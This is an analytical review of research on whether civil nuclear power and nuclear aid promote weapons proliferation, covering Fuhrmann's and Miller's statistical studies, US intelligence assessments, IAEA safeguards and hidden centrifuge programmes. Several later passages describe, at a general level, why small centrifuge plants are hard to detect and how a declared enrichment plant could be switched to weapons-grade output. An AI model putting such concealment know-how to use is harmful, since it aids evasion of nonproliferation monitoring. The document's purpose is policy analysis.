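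The index covers only 14 countries, chosen because they were of interest, and the boundaries of the zone come from the same cases that are supposed to illustrate it. The upper boundary is especially uncertain, because Argentina and Brazil must have passed through the zone on their way up, and Brazil was only a tenth of a point above it when it joined the treaty. The article describes the analysis as preliminary. The index still helps to explain Miller's result. A country with ten or more power reactors, imported fuel and no other nuclear plants would score 1 out of 10, or 2 if it also had a full set of research reactors, and both scores are lower than Libya's was.

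Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology extended the dataset to cover 1939 to 2012, so regressions like Miller's could be repeated with twelve more years of data (Kim, Park and Yim, 2020, *Updating the Determinants of Nuclear Proliferation Dataset*). Researchers there also combined public trade statistics with machine learning and conventional econometrics to test whether they could help assess the proliferation risk from nuclear power (Lee, Lim and Yim, 2026, *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*). Better methods may use the record more efficiently, but they can't increase the number of countries that have tried to build a bomb.

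New reactor owners could all stay peaceful for decades before their record made much difference to the estimates. Miller names Belarus, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as countries that began building power reactors after Way's data end in 2009. Three countries over at most 17 years give about 50 country-years. Even at the higher of Miller's two raw rates, 0.51% a year, we would expect only about 0.25 weapons programmes in that time.

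## Studies of nuclear aid and the spread of weapons

Miller found no clear link between power reactors and weapons, but political scientists who study nuclear aid have mostly reported one. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He found this even for help that exporters tend to regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann wrote that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. If he is right, the bargain at the centre of the NPT undermines the treaty's purpose, because the technology a government gets for renouncing the bomb makes it more likely to want one.

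### What Fuhrmann counted

Governments nearly always sign cooperation agreements before they exchange nuclear aid. James Keeley compiled a list of more than 2,000 of these agreements, and Fuhrmann's doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), explains how he used it to measure aid. He kept only the agreements that provided for an exchange. For each country and year, he then counted all the agreements signed so far that entitled the country to receive aid. The total never falls, because nobody can take knowledge back. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists still knew what France and other suppliers had taught them.

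By 2000 the average country had received about 15 agreements, and the United States had received the most, 396. Luxembourg, which has never begun to build a power reactor, had 63, well ahead of India with 39, probably because an agreement signed for the whole European Community counted once for each member. The measure also doesn't account for the size of an agreement, so a contract for a power station counts the same as an exchange of trainees.

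Fuhrmann's causal argument builds on an idea from the 1960s and 1970s called technological momentum. A civil programme trains people to handle radioactive materials, make fuel and run reactors, and it gives them experience in metallurgy and in predicting how neutrons behave. Each advance brings a weapon a little closer, so a country can get most of the way there before its leaders decide whether to build one. By then a bomb costs less, and some scientists and officials have an interest in building one. Earlier researchers had mostly argued that aid makes weapons feasible, and Fuhrmann adds that it also makes governments more willing to start a weapons programme.

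North Korea is one of his examples. The Soviet Union began training North Korean scientists in the late 1950s, eventually more than 300 of them, and finished a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. In the 1980s the North Koreans used what they had learned to build their own plant, which made the plutonium for their 2006 test. The case fits the claim about feasibility well. It is weaker evidence that the training made anyone want a bomb, because the start of the weapons programme is usually dated to 1980 or 1982, two decades after the training began.

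Fuhrmann uses South Africa as his example of temptation. Its policy-makers said that the weapons programme "came out of South Africa's technological can-do mentality", which he traces to cooperation with the United States. He adds in a footnote that the government felt increasingly isolated and feared the Cuban forces in neighbouring Angola. Because South Africa had both technical skill and security fears, we can't tell from its case alone which mattered, so he turned to statistics.

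### The size of the effect

The thesis uses a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long it takes until something happens. Its general form is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b·A + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …)

Here the hazard h(t) is roughly the chance that a country which has not yet started a weapons programme starts one in year t. The baseline h₀(t) can rise and fall freely over time. A is the number of agreements the country has received so far, and the X terms are its other characteristics. Each additional agreement multiplies the hazard by e^b.

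Fuhrmann took the other characteristics from Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, and Miller later used most of the same ones. Fuhrmann also ran everything twice, with Singh and Way's dates for weapons programmes and with those of Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. His coefficients give these increases in the hazard for each additional agreement:

| Outcome and source of dates | Agreements alone | With economic and political controls | Also allowing for sensitive aid |
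|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a programme (Singh and Way) | 1.7% | 11% | 9% |
| Starting a programme (Jo and Gartzke) | 1.6% | 12% | 10% |
| Acquiring a weapon (Singh and Way) | 1.5% | 12% | 13% |
| Acquiring a weapon (Jo and Gartzke) | 1.5% | 8% | 8% |

(For starting a programme, the last column also allows for NPT membership.)

The 11% increase compounds with each additional agreement. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year its weapons programme began on Singh and Way's dates. Fuhrmann says that its hazard was 88% higher in 1978, which is 8 times 11%, but the effects multiply in this model, so the correct figure is about 130%. If a country starts with a 0.2% chance a year of beginning a weapons programme, the rate in Miller's data for countries without reactors, eight more agreements would raise its chance of beginning one within forty years from about 8% to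 about 17%.

Other characteristics matter more. By the same estimates, a country with a long-standing rival has nearly ten times the hazard of a similar country without one, and a country past a basic threshold of industrial capacity has about four times the hazard of one below it. These differences give context for the 2009 article's finding about security threats. If aid multiplies a risk, it adds most where the risk is already high, so eight agreements for a country with a long-standing rival are far more worrying than eight for a country without one, such as Denmark.

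The estimate is also uncertain. On Singh and Way's dates, the 95% interval around the 11% runs from almost zero to about 24%. Those dates include only 13 countries that started a programme between 1950 and 2000, and the model estimates 12 coefficients from them. The problem is worse for acquisition, where the model estimates the same 12 coefficients from only seven countries that got the bomb in those years. It estimates, for example, that industrial capacity raises the hazard of acquisition by 16,200%. Industry surely helps, but such a large figure is a sign that seven cases are too few to estimate 12 coefficients reliably.

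In the first column of the table, which has no controls, each agreement goes with an increase of less than 2%. The effect is six times larger once the model controls for income, rivals and other factors. In Miller's regressions, by contrast, controls shrank the association between reactors and weapons. The effect of aid probably grows because most of the largest recipients, such as Japan, Italy, Belgium and Canada, were rich countries that never started a weapons programme on either set of dates. Aid looks dangerous only after the model adjusts for whatever kept those countries peaceful, so the result depends a good deal on whether that adjustment is right.

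The assumption that every agreement has the same proportional effect can't be right across the whole range. If it were, Luxembourg's 63 agreements would make it roughly 800 times as likely to start a weapons programme as an identical country with none. More plausibly, a country learns a lot from its first few agreements and very little from its fiftieth. The 11% would then be an average across countries whose true figures vary widely, so we can infer little from it about any particular sale.

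Fuhrmann's acquisition model covers every country without a bomb, including the great majority that never tried to build one, whereas Miller compared only countries already pursuing weapons and asked which of them succeeded. If aid led more governments to start but did nothing to help them finish, more of the countries with aid would still end up with weapons, because more of them had tried. The increase would then be about the same at both stages, and on Singh and Way's dates it is, at 11% and 12%. So the model does not show that ordinary aid helps a country complete a bomb, though the examples make it likely that it sometimes has.

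From these results Fuhrmann concludes that "we cannot have nuclear energy without nuclear weapons", whatever technical and legal safeguards governments adopt. The evidence for this is thin, because he counts a research reactor supplied in the 1950s with few conditions the same as a sale made in the 1990s under full inspection, so his data can't show whether stricter conditions helped. The thesis's findings on the NPT are evidence against his conclusion. Fuhrmann had to leave membership out of his acquisition models because no country had ever acquired a weapon while it belonged to the treaty. On Singh and Way's dates, members were also about 90% less likely to start a weapons programme than similar non-members. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, the reduction is about 55% and not statistically significant.

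### All aid, or only the sensitive kind?

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the journal that published it, with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. How much of his result holds depends on whether all aid matters or only sensitive aid, and on whether countries that already want weapons seek out more aid.

Matthew Kroenig had already reached a narrower conclusion on the first point. He found that countries receiving sensitive nuclear assistance, in which he also counted supplies of weapon-grade material, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, because the help got them past the hardest technical and strategic obstacles. Twelve countries had received such help since 1950. He found no such effect for ordinary civil aid.

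Fuhrmann thinks that Kroenig missed the effect of ordinary aid because of how he measured it. Kroenig used a yes-or-no variable that switches on in the year a country first gets help to build a research or power reactor and stays on after that. A country with one small research reactor therefore gets the same value as one that has received help for forty years. This criticism is fair, but Fuhrmann's own count also loses information, because it gives a training course as much weight as a power station. Kroenig's variable is also closer than Fuhrmann's to what Miller measured. When researchers have compared countries that got reactors, or help in building them, with countries that didn't, they have tended to find little effect.

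Fuhrmann put both kinds of aid into one model, so their effects can be compared directly. His coefficients imply that sensitive assistance multiplies the hazard of acquiring a weapon by about 7.7 on Singh and Way's dates and 5.6 on Jo and Gartzke's. One sensitive transfer therefore has about the same estimated effect as 17 to 22 ordinary agreements, more than the average country received in half a century. The interval around the 7.7 estimate runs from 1.2 to nearly 50, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But the order of magnitude makes sense, because producing the nuclear material is by far the hardest part of building a bomb, and that is the part sensitive aid helps with.

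He also concludes that sensitive aid matters more for acquiring weapons than for deciding to seek them, which goes a little beyond his results. In the models of starting a programme, the estimated multiplier for sensitive aid ranges from 3 to 12, which is no smaller on the whole than for acquisition. These estimates are just less certain, and only one is statistically significant.

Even so, the two positions are compatible. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) describe both in their introduction to a collection of articles based on new nuclear data. Kroenig argues that sensitive transfers can increase the risk of proliferation, and Fuhrmann argues in his 2012 book that peaceful cooperation agreements can too. For a government deciding what to export, the difference in size between the two effects matters more than whether the smaller one is exactly zero.

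### Inspectors' aid and home-grown capacity

In the same collection, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow study the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the multilateral version of the Atoms for Peace bargain. According to Miller's survey of this research, they found that countries receiving the programme's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This result is useful because the supplier is the IAEA rather than a government. A government that exports a reactor may be rewarding an ally or strengthening a rival's enemy, and those motives could by themselves explain why recipients are unusually interested in weapons. The IAEA has less reason to choose recipients that way. However, governments ask the agency for particular projects, and a government considering a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. The finding is specific to fuel-cycle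 projects, so it is no evidence against the agency's work in medicine or farming.

Jo and Gartzke left foreign aid aside and looked at what a country could do for itself. Their index gives one point for each of seven resources:

- uranium deposits
- metallurgists
- chemical engineers
- nuclear engineers, physicists or chemists
- specialists in electronics and explosives
- the capacity to produce nitric acid
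- the capacity to generate electricity

Countries with higher scores were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The study also used the number of years since 1938, when fission was discovered, as a measure of the gradual spread of nuclear knowledge around the world. Fuhrmann objects that knowledge does not spread evenly: India received a great deal of help and Lebanon none, yet both have the same value on this measure in any given year.

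A country can't build a bomb without most of the items on the index, so we would expect the index to predict weapons. Miller calls a test of whether general nuclear know-how is associated with proliferation "close to tautological". The index is useful as a control, because it lets researchers test whether aid or reactors add anything to what a country could already do. But it is weak evidence against civil nuclear power, since Sweden would score well on it even if it had no reactors.

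Some scholars doubt that foreign help is as effective as these findings suggest. In his 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me", Alexander Montgomery argued that assistance can impede the nuclear programme that receives it. Libya bought enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan's network, which is sensitive aid on any definition, but it never came close to a weapon. According to Fuhrmann's thesis, 18 countries had shown an interest in centrifuge technology, and only about half ever got it, whether by developing it, buying it or acquiring it covertly. None of this contradicts Kroenig's result, which is an average and can be positive even if several recipients wasted their help. But it does mean that the hardware a country receives is a poor measure of how much capability it gains.

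### Do countries that want weapons seek more aid?

Aid and weapons could go together because aid tempts governments to seek weapons, or because governments that want weapons ask for aid. Fuhrmann's study of who receives civil nuclear aid provides good evidence that the second happens. He found that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive aid, while those that had made a legal commitment to renounce weapons were less likely to.

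The explanation lies largely with the suppliers. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, reports that states give nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to build up the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. He found very little sign that they were guided by concern about proliferation. China's exports to Pakistan fit this pattern, since a Pakistan with nuclear technology keeps India occupied. But a country that gets aid because it is an enemy's enemy also faces a hostile state, which gives it its own reasons to want a bomb. Fuhrmann's models control for rivalries and military disputes, which removes some of the resulting bias but probably not all of it.

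These findings also limit what the aid studies can show about the NPT bargain, under which countries were supposed to get technology in return for renouncing weapons. For much of 1950 to 2000, suppliers provided technology for strategic reasons, and countries that had renounced weapons were at a disadvantage. Fuhrmann's data therefore mostly describe aid given without much regard for restraint. They are a reason to be wary of giving aid that way, but weaker evidence of how the bargain would work if suppliers enforced it.

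To separate cause from effect, Fuhrmann estimated two equations together, one for how many agreements a country has received and one for whether it is pursuing weapons. In the second, he replaced the actual number of agreements with the number predicted by the first, so that agreements a country obtained because it wanted a bomb should no longer distort the result. Agreements still had a positive and statistically significant effect on weapons pursuit, and he found the same with a different two-equation method.

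This method works only with variables that affect the number of agreements and have no separate influence on the wish for weapons. The price of oil, which he includes, is a reasonable candidate, because expensive oil makes nuclear power attractive and is unlikely to make anyone want a bomb. Other variables he uses are harder to defend. One is whether the country is a rival of a superpower, which is an obvious motive for building nuclear weapons. Another is Jo and Gartzke's index of nuclear resources, which they had found to predict weapons directly. If such variables influence proliferation separately, the estimated effect of the agreements will wrongly include that influence.

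The size of the estimate also depends heavily on which dates are used. The coefficient on agreements is 1.70 with Singh and Way's dates and 0.57 with Jo and Gartzke's, because the two lists differ on whether and when a handful of countries count as pursuing weapons. Their start dates differ by nine years for Iraq's programme and eleven for Iran's. The check makes pure reverse causation less likely, but I would be reluctant to put much weight on it beyond that.

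By 2016, quantitative researchers had identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, all drawn from the same few cases. Mark Bell reviewed them that year and found that most predict poorly. This is unsurprising, because there are only roughly 15 starts to explain, about one for every two predictors. If researchers try enough combinations of variables on so small a sample, some will pass the usual significance test by luck and then fail on cases that were not used to fit the model.

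Bell's criticism applies to the aid studies as well as to rival studies. It weakens Miller's finding less, since he looked for an effect and found none. But a null result isn't necessarily more reliable, because having too few cases will hide real effects as easily as it produces false ones.

### Why aid and reactors give different answers

Fuhrmann and Miller used closely related lists of weapons programmes and similar controls, yet Fuhrmann found a link and Miller did not. The simplest explanation is that Fuhrmann counted agreements while Miller counted reactors. A good deal of evidence shows that countries can sign agreements without building reactors. According to Miller, 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed at least one agreement related to nuclear power between 1945 and 2003 but never began building a power station. They include Chile, Denmark, Indonesia, New Zealand and Vietnam.

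It also includes Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which are five of the seven countries that Miller lists as pursuing weapons without an energy programme (it omits China and Israel). This accounts for much of the puzzle, because each of the five can strengthen a link between agreements and weapons but weakens a link between reactors and weapons, so both researchers could be right about the same country.

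This evidence has limits. Of the five countries, the dates behind Fuhrmann's thesis include only Iraq and Libya as pursuers of weapons, because Way added the other three later. A country may also have signed its agreement after it began seeking a bomb. And Fuhrmann's result isn't confined to training courses and research reactors, because when he separated the agreements by type in his book, those concerning nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons. The overlap does show that many of the agreements never led to a power station.

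Differences in the controls are a less promising explanation, and Miller and Fuhrmann have both partly tested it. Miller's results did not change significantly when he put back NPT membership and nuclear capacity. When Fuhrmann added NPT membership and sensitive aid to his model, the effect of each agreement on starting a programme fell only from 11% to 9%. Neither change brings the two studies' results much closer. A better test would include both agreements and reactors in one model, to see whether a power station adds any risk for a country that has already received a given amount of aid. The variables Miller reports restoring did not include agreements.

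Another possibility is that the results barely conflict. If a country received eight agreements on its way to a power station, Fuhrmann's estimate would imply that its hazard rose by a factor of 2.3. That is close to Miller's raw ratio of 2.5 and well inside the wide interval around it. Agreements are easier to study than power reactors, because nearly every country has some and the number varies widely. But Miller's models with controls gave much smaller or negative estimates, so low statistical power probably explains only part of the disagreement.

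The most interesting explanation, though the least tested, is that a small amount of aid may give a country knowledge without giving it much to lose. If foreign scientists have trained a few hundred engineers and then gone home, a supplier that discovers a weapons programme has little left to withdraw. A country that gets a large share of its electricity from imported reactors and fuel has more to lose if its supplier cuts it off. Miller hints at this when he writes that energy programmes have "different political vulnerabilities" from smaller research programmes and should therefore be studied separately. On this view, aid is most dangerous early on, and the risk may fall as a country comes to depend on its power stations.

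If dependence on suppliers restrains governments, countries that signed power agreements but never built reactors should have sought weapons more often than countries that did build. Miller's lists allow a crude check. Of the 24 countries that signed and never built, five pursued weapons, or 21%. Of the 33 countries that had an energy programme before any pursuit of weapons, five later pursued them, or 15%. The difference is in the expected direction, but reclassifying two countries would reverse it, and the comparison ignores when the agreements were signed and how rich or threatened the countries were. These statistics are too weak to make the idea more than a conjecture. The better evidence for it is what particular governments did when a supplier threatened to cut them off.

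## Intelligence and inspection: are programmes with reactors easier to detect?

A supplier can threaten to cut a country off only if somebody has noticed that the country is working on a bomb. Miller argues that power reactors make detection more likely, for three reasons. A country with an energy programme regularly buys equipment and materials from foreign firms, so intelligence agencies can follow the purchases and try to infiltrate the programme. Its reactors, research centres and scientists are easy to find and watch. And its plants are usually under safeguards, because the country belongs to the NPT or the seller insists on them.

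He expects scrutiny to be harshest when a country also wants enrichment or reprocessing plants, which are hard to justify economically for a few reactors. Brazil, South Korea and three other countries tried to import such technology in the 1970s, and each time the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or tightening the safeguards.

A government that uses an energy programme as cover could still design its weapon and build extra plants in secret. But it would have to do so while foreign suppliers and inspectors visit, whereas a government without an energy programme can hide nearly everything from the start.

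### Sixty American assessments

To test the idea, Miller used data from Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, who collected declassified US intelligence assessments of other countries' weapons programmes. They judged whether each one had underestimated the programme's progress, overestimated it or got it about right. Sixty of the assessments concern countries on Way's list of those that pursued weapons, fifteen countries in all. Miller reports percentages, which imply these numbers:

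| US assessment of the weapons programme | Country had a power reactor running or under construction | Country had neither |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4 (14.8%) | 17 (51.5%) |
| About right | 10 (37%) | 11 (33%) |
| Too high | 13 (48.1%) | 5 (15.2%) |
| Total | 27 | 33 |

American analysts were more than three times as likely to underestimate a weapons programme if the country had no power reactors. The difference is statistically significant, even after controlling for the year and for whether the country was an American ally or adversary. But the analysts were wrong almost as often about countries with reactors, where most of their mistakes were overestimates.

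This pattern could appear even if reactors did not make programmes easier to detect. If analysts assumed that any country with a reactor was further along than it looked, they would underestimate fewer programmes and overestimate more, whatever intelligence they received. Better detection should also raise the share of correct assessments, but on this measure the share is barely higher in countries with reactors. Miller's narrower measure, which counts only reactors in operation, is more encouraging. Both kinds of error were less common in countries with operating reactors, which suggests that analysts were mostly alarmed by reactors still under construction. However, the fall in underestimates was no longer statistically significant.

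The sixty assessments also cover only fifteen countries, an average of four each, and analysts who misjudge a programme one year will often repeat the mistake the next. The simple significance tests treat all sixty as independent, so they overstate how much evidence there is.

The effect of reactors on detection is also hard to separate from the effect of being an American ally. Miller classes six of the fifteen countries as American allies: Argentina, Brazil, France, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. All six had a power reactor running or under construction at some point while they were seeking weapons. Of the six he classes as adversaries, only Iran clearly did. American officials presumably found it easier to learn what was happening in South Korea than in North Korea, with or without a reactor. Miller controls for alliances, but there are too few allies without reactors and adversaries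 with them to allow much comparison.

Miller warns that governments choose which documents to declassify and may hold back those that show they missed a weapons programme. This would distort his comparison only if they withheld more of these documents about one group than about the other, which nobody outside the agencies can check.

### A rival count

Archival research by Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, partly contradicts Miller's results. Bollfrass, who described the work in about 2018 on the political science website Good Authority, compared how well American, British and German intelligence agencies tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. The agencies were more likely to misjudge programmes that produced nuclear energy, apparently because large and complex programmes are hard to follow even with more information. Their assessments of programmes that relied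 heavily on imports were also less accurate, which counts against the first of Miller's three reasons. For example, British and American intelligence agencies watched A. Q. Khan buying equipment abroad but still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

The two datasets differ widely on how accurate intelligence assessments are and on which way they err. Bollfrass calculates that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time and that, since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. In Miller's sample of 60 assessments, only 21 were about right, while 21 were too low and 18 too high. Part of the gap in accuracy probably arises because Miller looked only at countries that sought weapons. Analysts score much higher if they also get credit for saying that a country with no interest in the bomb won't build one. That doesn't explain the different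 mix of errors, so the researchers must also have scored the documents differently.

Bollfrass and Miller agree that inspections aid detection. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to coincide with better intelligence assessments, since even inspectors who only check the records of declared plants make secret work harder to hide. Safeguards are therefore the best supported of Miller's three reasons.

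India shows that a country can surprise people who are watching it closely. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, describes what Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee told ministers. In 1965 the committee thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which was too pessimistic. In 1969 it thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years, and it promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one. It added that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice and probably conceal the work. Ministers got no such warning before India exploded its device in May 1974.

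The British knew a good deal about India's reactors, but not whether its leaders would decide to use them for a bomb. For much of the period, the leaders themselves had not decided. The comparison found that, in both countries, more information about intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate. A government's refusal to sign agreements was often more revealing. A country that rejected the NPT or resisted safeguards was keeping open the option of building a bomb, and analysts could see that without spies.

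### What false alarms can cost

Miller's 48.1% is the rate at which analysts thought a real weapons programme was further along than it was. His sample includes only countries listed as having sought weapons, so the figure doesn't measure how often analysts wrongly suspected countries with reactors but no weapons programme, such as Belgium or Finland. Overestimating a real programme can be useful, because it prompts other governments to act early. Miller also finds that countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy programme were more likely to face American sanctions.

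The best-known false alarm, over Iraq before the 2003 invasion, did not involve power reactors. American intelligence greatly exaggerated the country's weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein's government had deceived earlier inspectors, was cooperating poorly with the new ones and seems to have encouraged doubt about its weapons to deter Iran. Inspections had worked, but American analysts did not accept that they had. Iraq's example suggests that a country with a history of deception may be unable to prove its innocence even when inspectors find nothing.

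Governments alarmed by other countries' nuclear programmes have also attacked civil plants. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that countries attacked nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times during the Iran-Iraq War, although as part of a wider campaign against economic targets.

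Some attacks that never happened could have been far worse. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the strike might well have started a war. Pakistan was building a bomb, but a mistaken belief that it was could have led to the same order. Fuhrmann finds that attacks are most likely when the two states have fought before and the target is a dictatorship. The risk is therefore small for a reactor in Switzerland but may be large for the same reactor in the Middle East.

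### Programmes hidden without power stations

If energy programmes attract attention, a government that wants to build nuclear weapons in secret has reason to avoid having one. Israel had no nuclear energy programme, and it is Miller's clearest example of this approach succeeding. American intelligence did not learn of Israel's weapons programme until a few years after work on the French-aided reactor began, and tended to underestimate its progress throughout the 1960s.

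Reactors are large and outsiders usually find them, but working out what a reactor is for can take years. North Korea began building its reactor at Yongbyon in 1980, and the United States noticed it in 1982. Two years later, American analysts realised that the reactor was larger than they had thought and better suited to making plutonium. They became convinced that North Korea wanted weapons only in 1989, seven years after finding the reactor, and by then the country was already working on a reprocessing plant. When the United States organised international pressure in 1992, the IAEA concluded that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

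Syria tried something similar when it built a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, before it had started running, and Syria then bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Israel had first asked President Bush to carry out the raid. He refused because of the political damage from bombing a sovereign country without warning, but hardly any leaders condemned Israel when it went ahead alone.

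Iraq is the most instructive case because it tried both an open route and a secret one. The open route was Osirak, a foreign-supplied reactor under inspection. After Israel destroyed it, American analysts kept watching for signs that Iraq was replacing it. In June 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". It judged that a weapons capability by the 1990s depended critically on Iraq getting a sizeable reactor from abroad fairly soon, "preferably a power reactor".

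Iraq turned to enrichment instead. It started a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). The work went badly until several disaffected German engineers helped Iraq build a modified version of an old Urenco machine, which it tested just before the 1991 Gulf War. American bombers missed some nuclear sites in that war because nobody in Washington knew they existed or where they were. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapons capability, and the war that stopped it was not mainly about nuclear weapons.

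The CIA's mistake supports Miller's claim that reactors draw attention. But it also suggests that analysts who expect a bomb to come from a reactor may look less closely at countries without reactors, a problem Miller discusses less.

A reactor programme does not guarantee that outsiders will find a hidden plant. Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years when a non-governmental group revealed the project in August 2002. The Bushehr reactor project gave foreign intelligence agencies good reason to watch Iran, but for most of that time they either missed the centrifuge work or did not disclose it.

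### Centrifuges anyone can build

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, argues that almost any state could build hidden plants like these, because it could now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, highlights the central figure in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*: thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help.

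Uranium enrichment can now be done with far less space and electricity than in 1945, when the American plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of that plant with a small centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the smaller plant, it would fit in a school cafeteria, and one diesel generator could power it. Kemp put the cost in 2014 at perhaps $20 million.

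Such a plant is also very hard to find. Wood and colleagues put its typical power use at 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a food services building and too little to stand out in infrared images. The older gaseous-diffusion plants used about 10,000 watts per square metre. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in and very little uranium gas out. Instruments can't pick up the traces from more than a few kilometres away, so inspectors need to know roughly where the plant is before they can detect it.

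An early study by the US Atomic Energy Commission, described by the National Security Archive, estimated that countries with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and outside help to build a centrifuge plant, and would find it difficult to keep one completely secret. But Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary machine tools improved.

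Kemp may overstate how easy it is to build centrifuges without help. In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*, he says that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed for this reason. The countries that most worried other governments also tended to get help. Pakistan used Urenco designs, Iran and Libya bought from Khan, and Iraq had help from German engineers. If building centrifuges without help were as easy as Kemp suggests, it is odd that so many of these countries risked buying on the black market. But buying may have been quicker, and a country that can't buy centrifuges may still manage to build them.

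Miller cites Kemp's finding that most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves did so undetected. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the group includes countries like Italy and Sweden, which few people were watching for signs of a bomb. But the data omit any plant that was never found, so the true share that went undetected could be higher.

Kemp's argument weakens the case for refusing to sell reactors. A determined government does not need a power station to build a bomb, so a refusal may hinder it little, while the seller loses inspectors, contacts with the country's engineers and a means of pressure. The argument weakens the case for refusing to sell enrichment plants much less. As Jenkins notes, Kemp accepts that export controls slow a programme and keep high-performance machines out of reach.

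Reactors do help a government that wants a bomb in one way, because they give it a civilian reason to own centrifuges. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if enriching uranium at home cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. A government can therefore present its own enrichment plant as cheap insurance against a fuel cut-off, and it may be telling the truth. Offering a reactor on condition that the recipient imports its fuel and does not enrich uranium is therefore very different from offering a reactor alone.

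If so many countries could build centrifuges, technical difficulty can't be the main reason only nine have the bomb. Kemp argues that most governments value their economic and security ties more than a weapon they have no urgent need for. He would put more effort into reducing the threats and the prestige that make governments want the bomb.

### What inspectors can find

Safeguards are supposed to deter countries from making a bomb by detecting misuse early enough for other governments to react, but they can't physically stop a country that tries. They work best on material and plants that the country has declared. A light water reactor is easy to check because its fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count.

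Inspectors can also catch a false declaration. In the early 1990s the IAEA found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT. The agency had found the problem, but what happened next depended on what other governments were willing to do.

Declared enrichment plants are much harder to safeguard. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and operators can empty it in less than an hour. Even with early designs, uranium needs to pass through only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade. Wood and colleagues explain that the operators of a fuel plant could feed its low-enriched product back in and start making highly enriched uranium within days. Even if inspectors detected this promptly, a large enough plant could produce enough for a weapon before other governments had agreed on a response.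 Countries that run power reactors on imported fuel don't present this problem.

The original inspection system was very weak at detecting undeclared sites, and it largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. That discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to information and places. The Protocol applies only in states that consent to it, and Iran signed it in 2003 but has not ratified it. Access is also of limited use if nobody knows where to look. The last stage, turning nuclear material into a weapon, can take place in small laboratories that give off few signs (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*), so inspectors concentrate on the material.

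The record looks good, though it includes only the programmes that somebody found. Jenkins, writing soon after Kemp's article appeared, counted nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the NPT. By his account, all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. Allison and Herzog also judge that the IAEA and national intelligence agencies kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. But the failure to detect North Korea's enrichment plant is recent enough to be worrying. In 2008 Wood and colleagues reported no evidence that North Korea had such a plant. In November 2010 North Korea showed a finished one to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Henderson (2010) observed in *Centrifuges in North Korea Force a Recalculation of Iran's Nuclear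 Progress* that this raised questions about American intelligence.

Monitoring has improved since then. Commercial satellites now take detailed pictures every day, and analysts use AI to search them for changes. Intelligence agencies run similar software over shipping and financial records to spot illicit purchases, and the IAEA is applying machine learning to its remote monitoring. Allison and Herzog report that combining AI with heat-sensing satellites shows early promise, but automatic detection remains difficult because governments disguise their plants.

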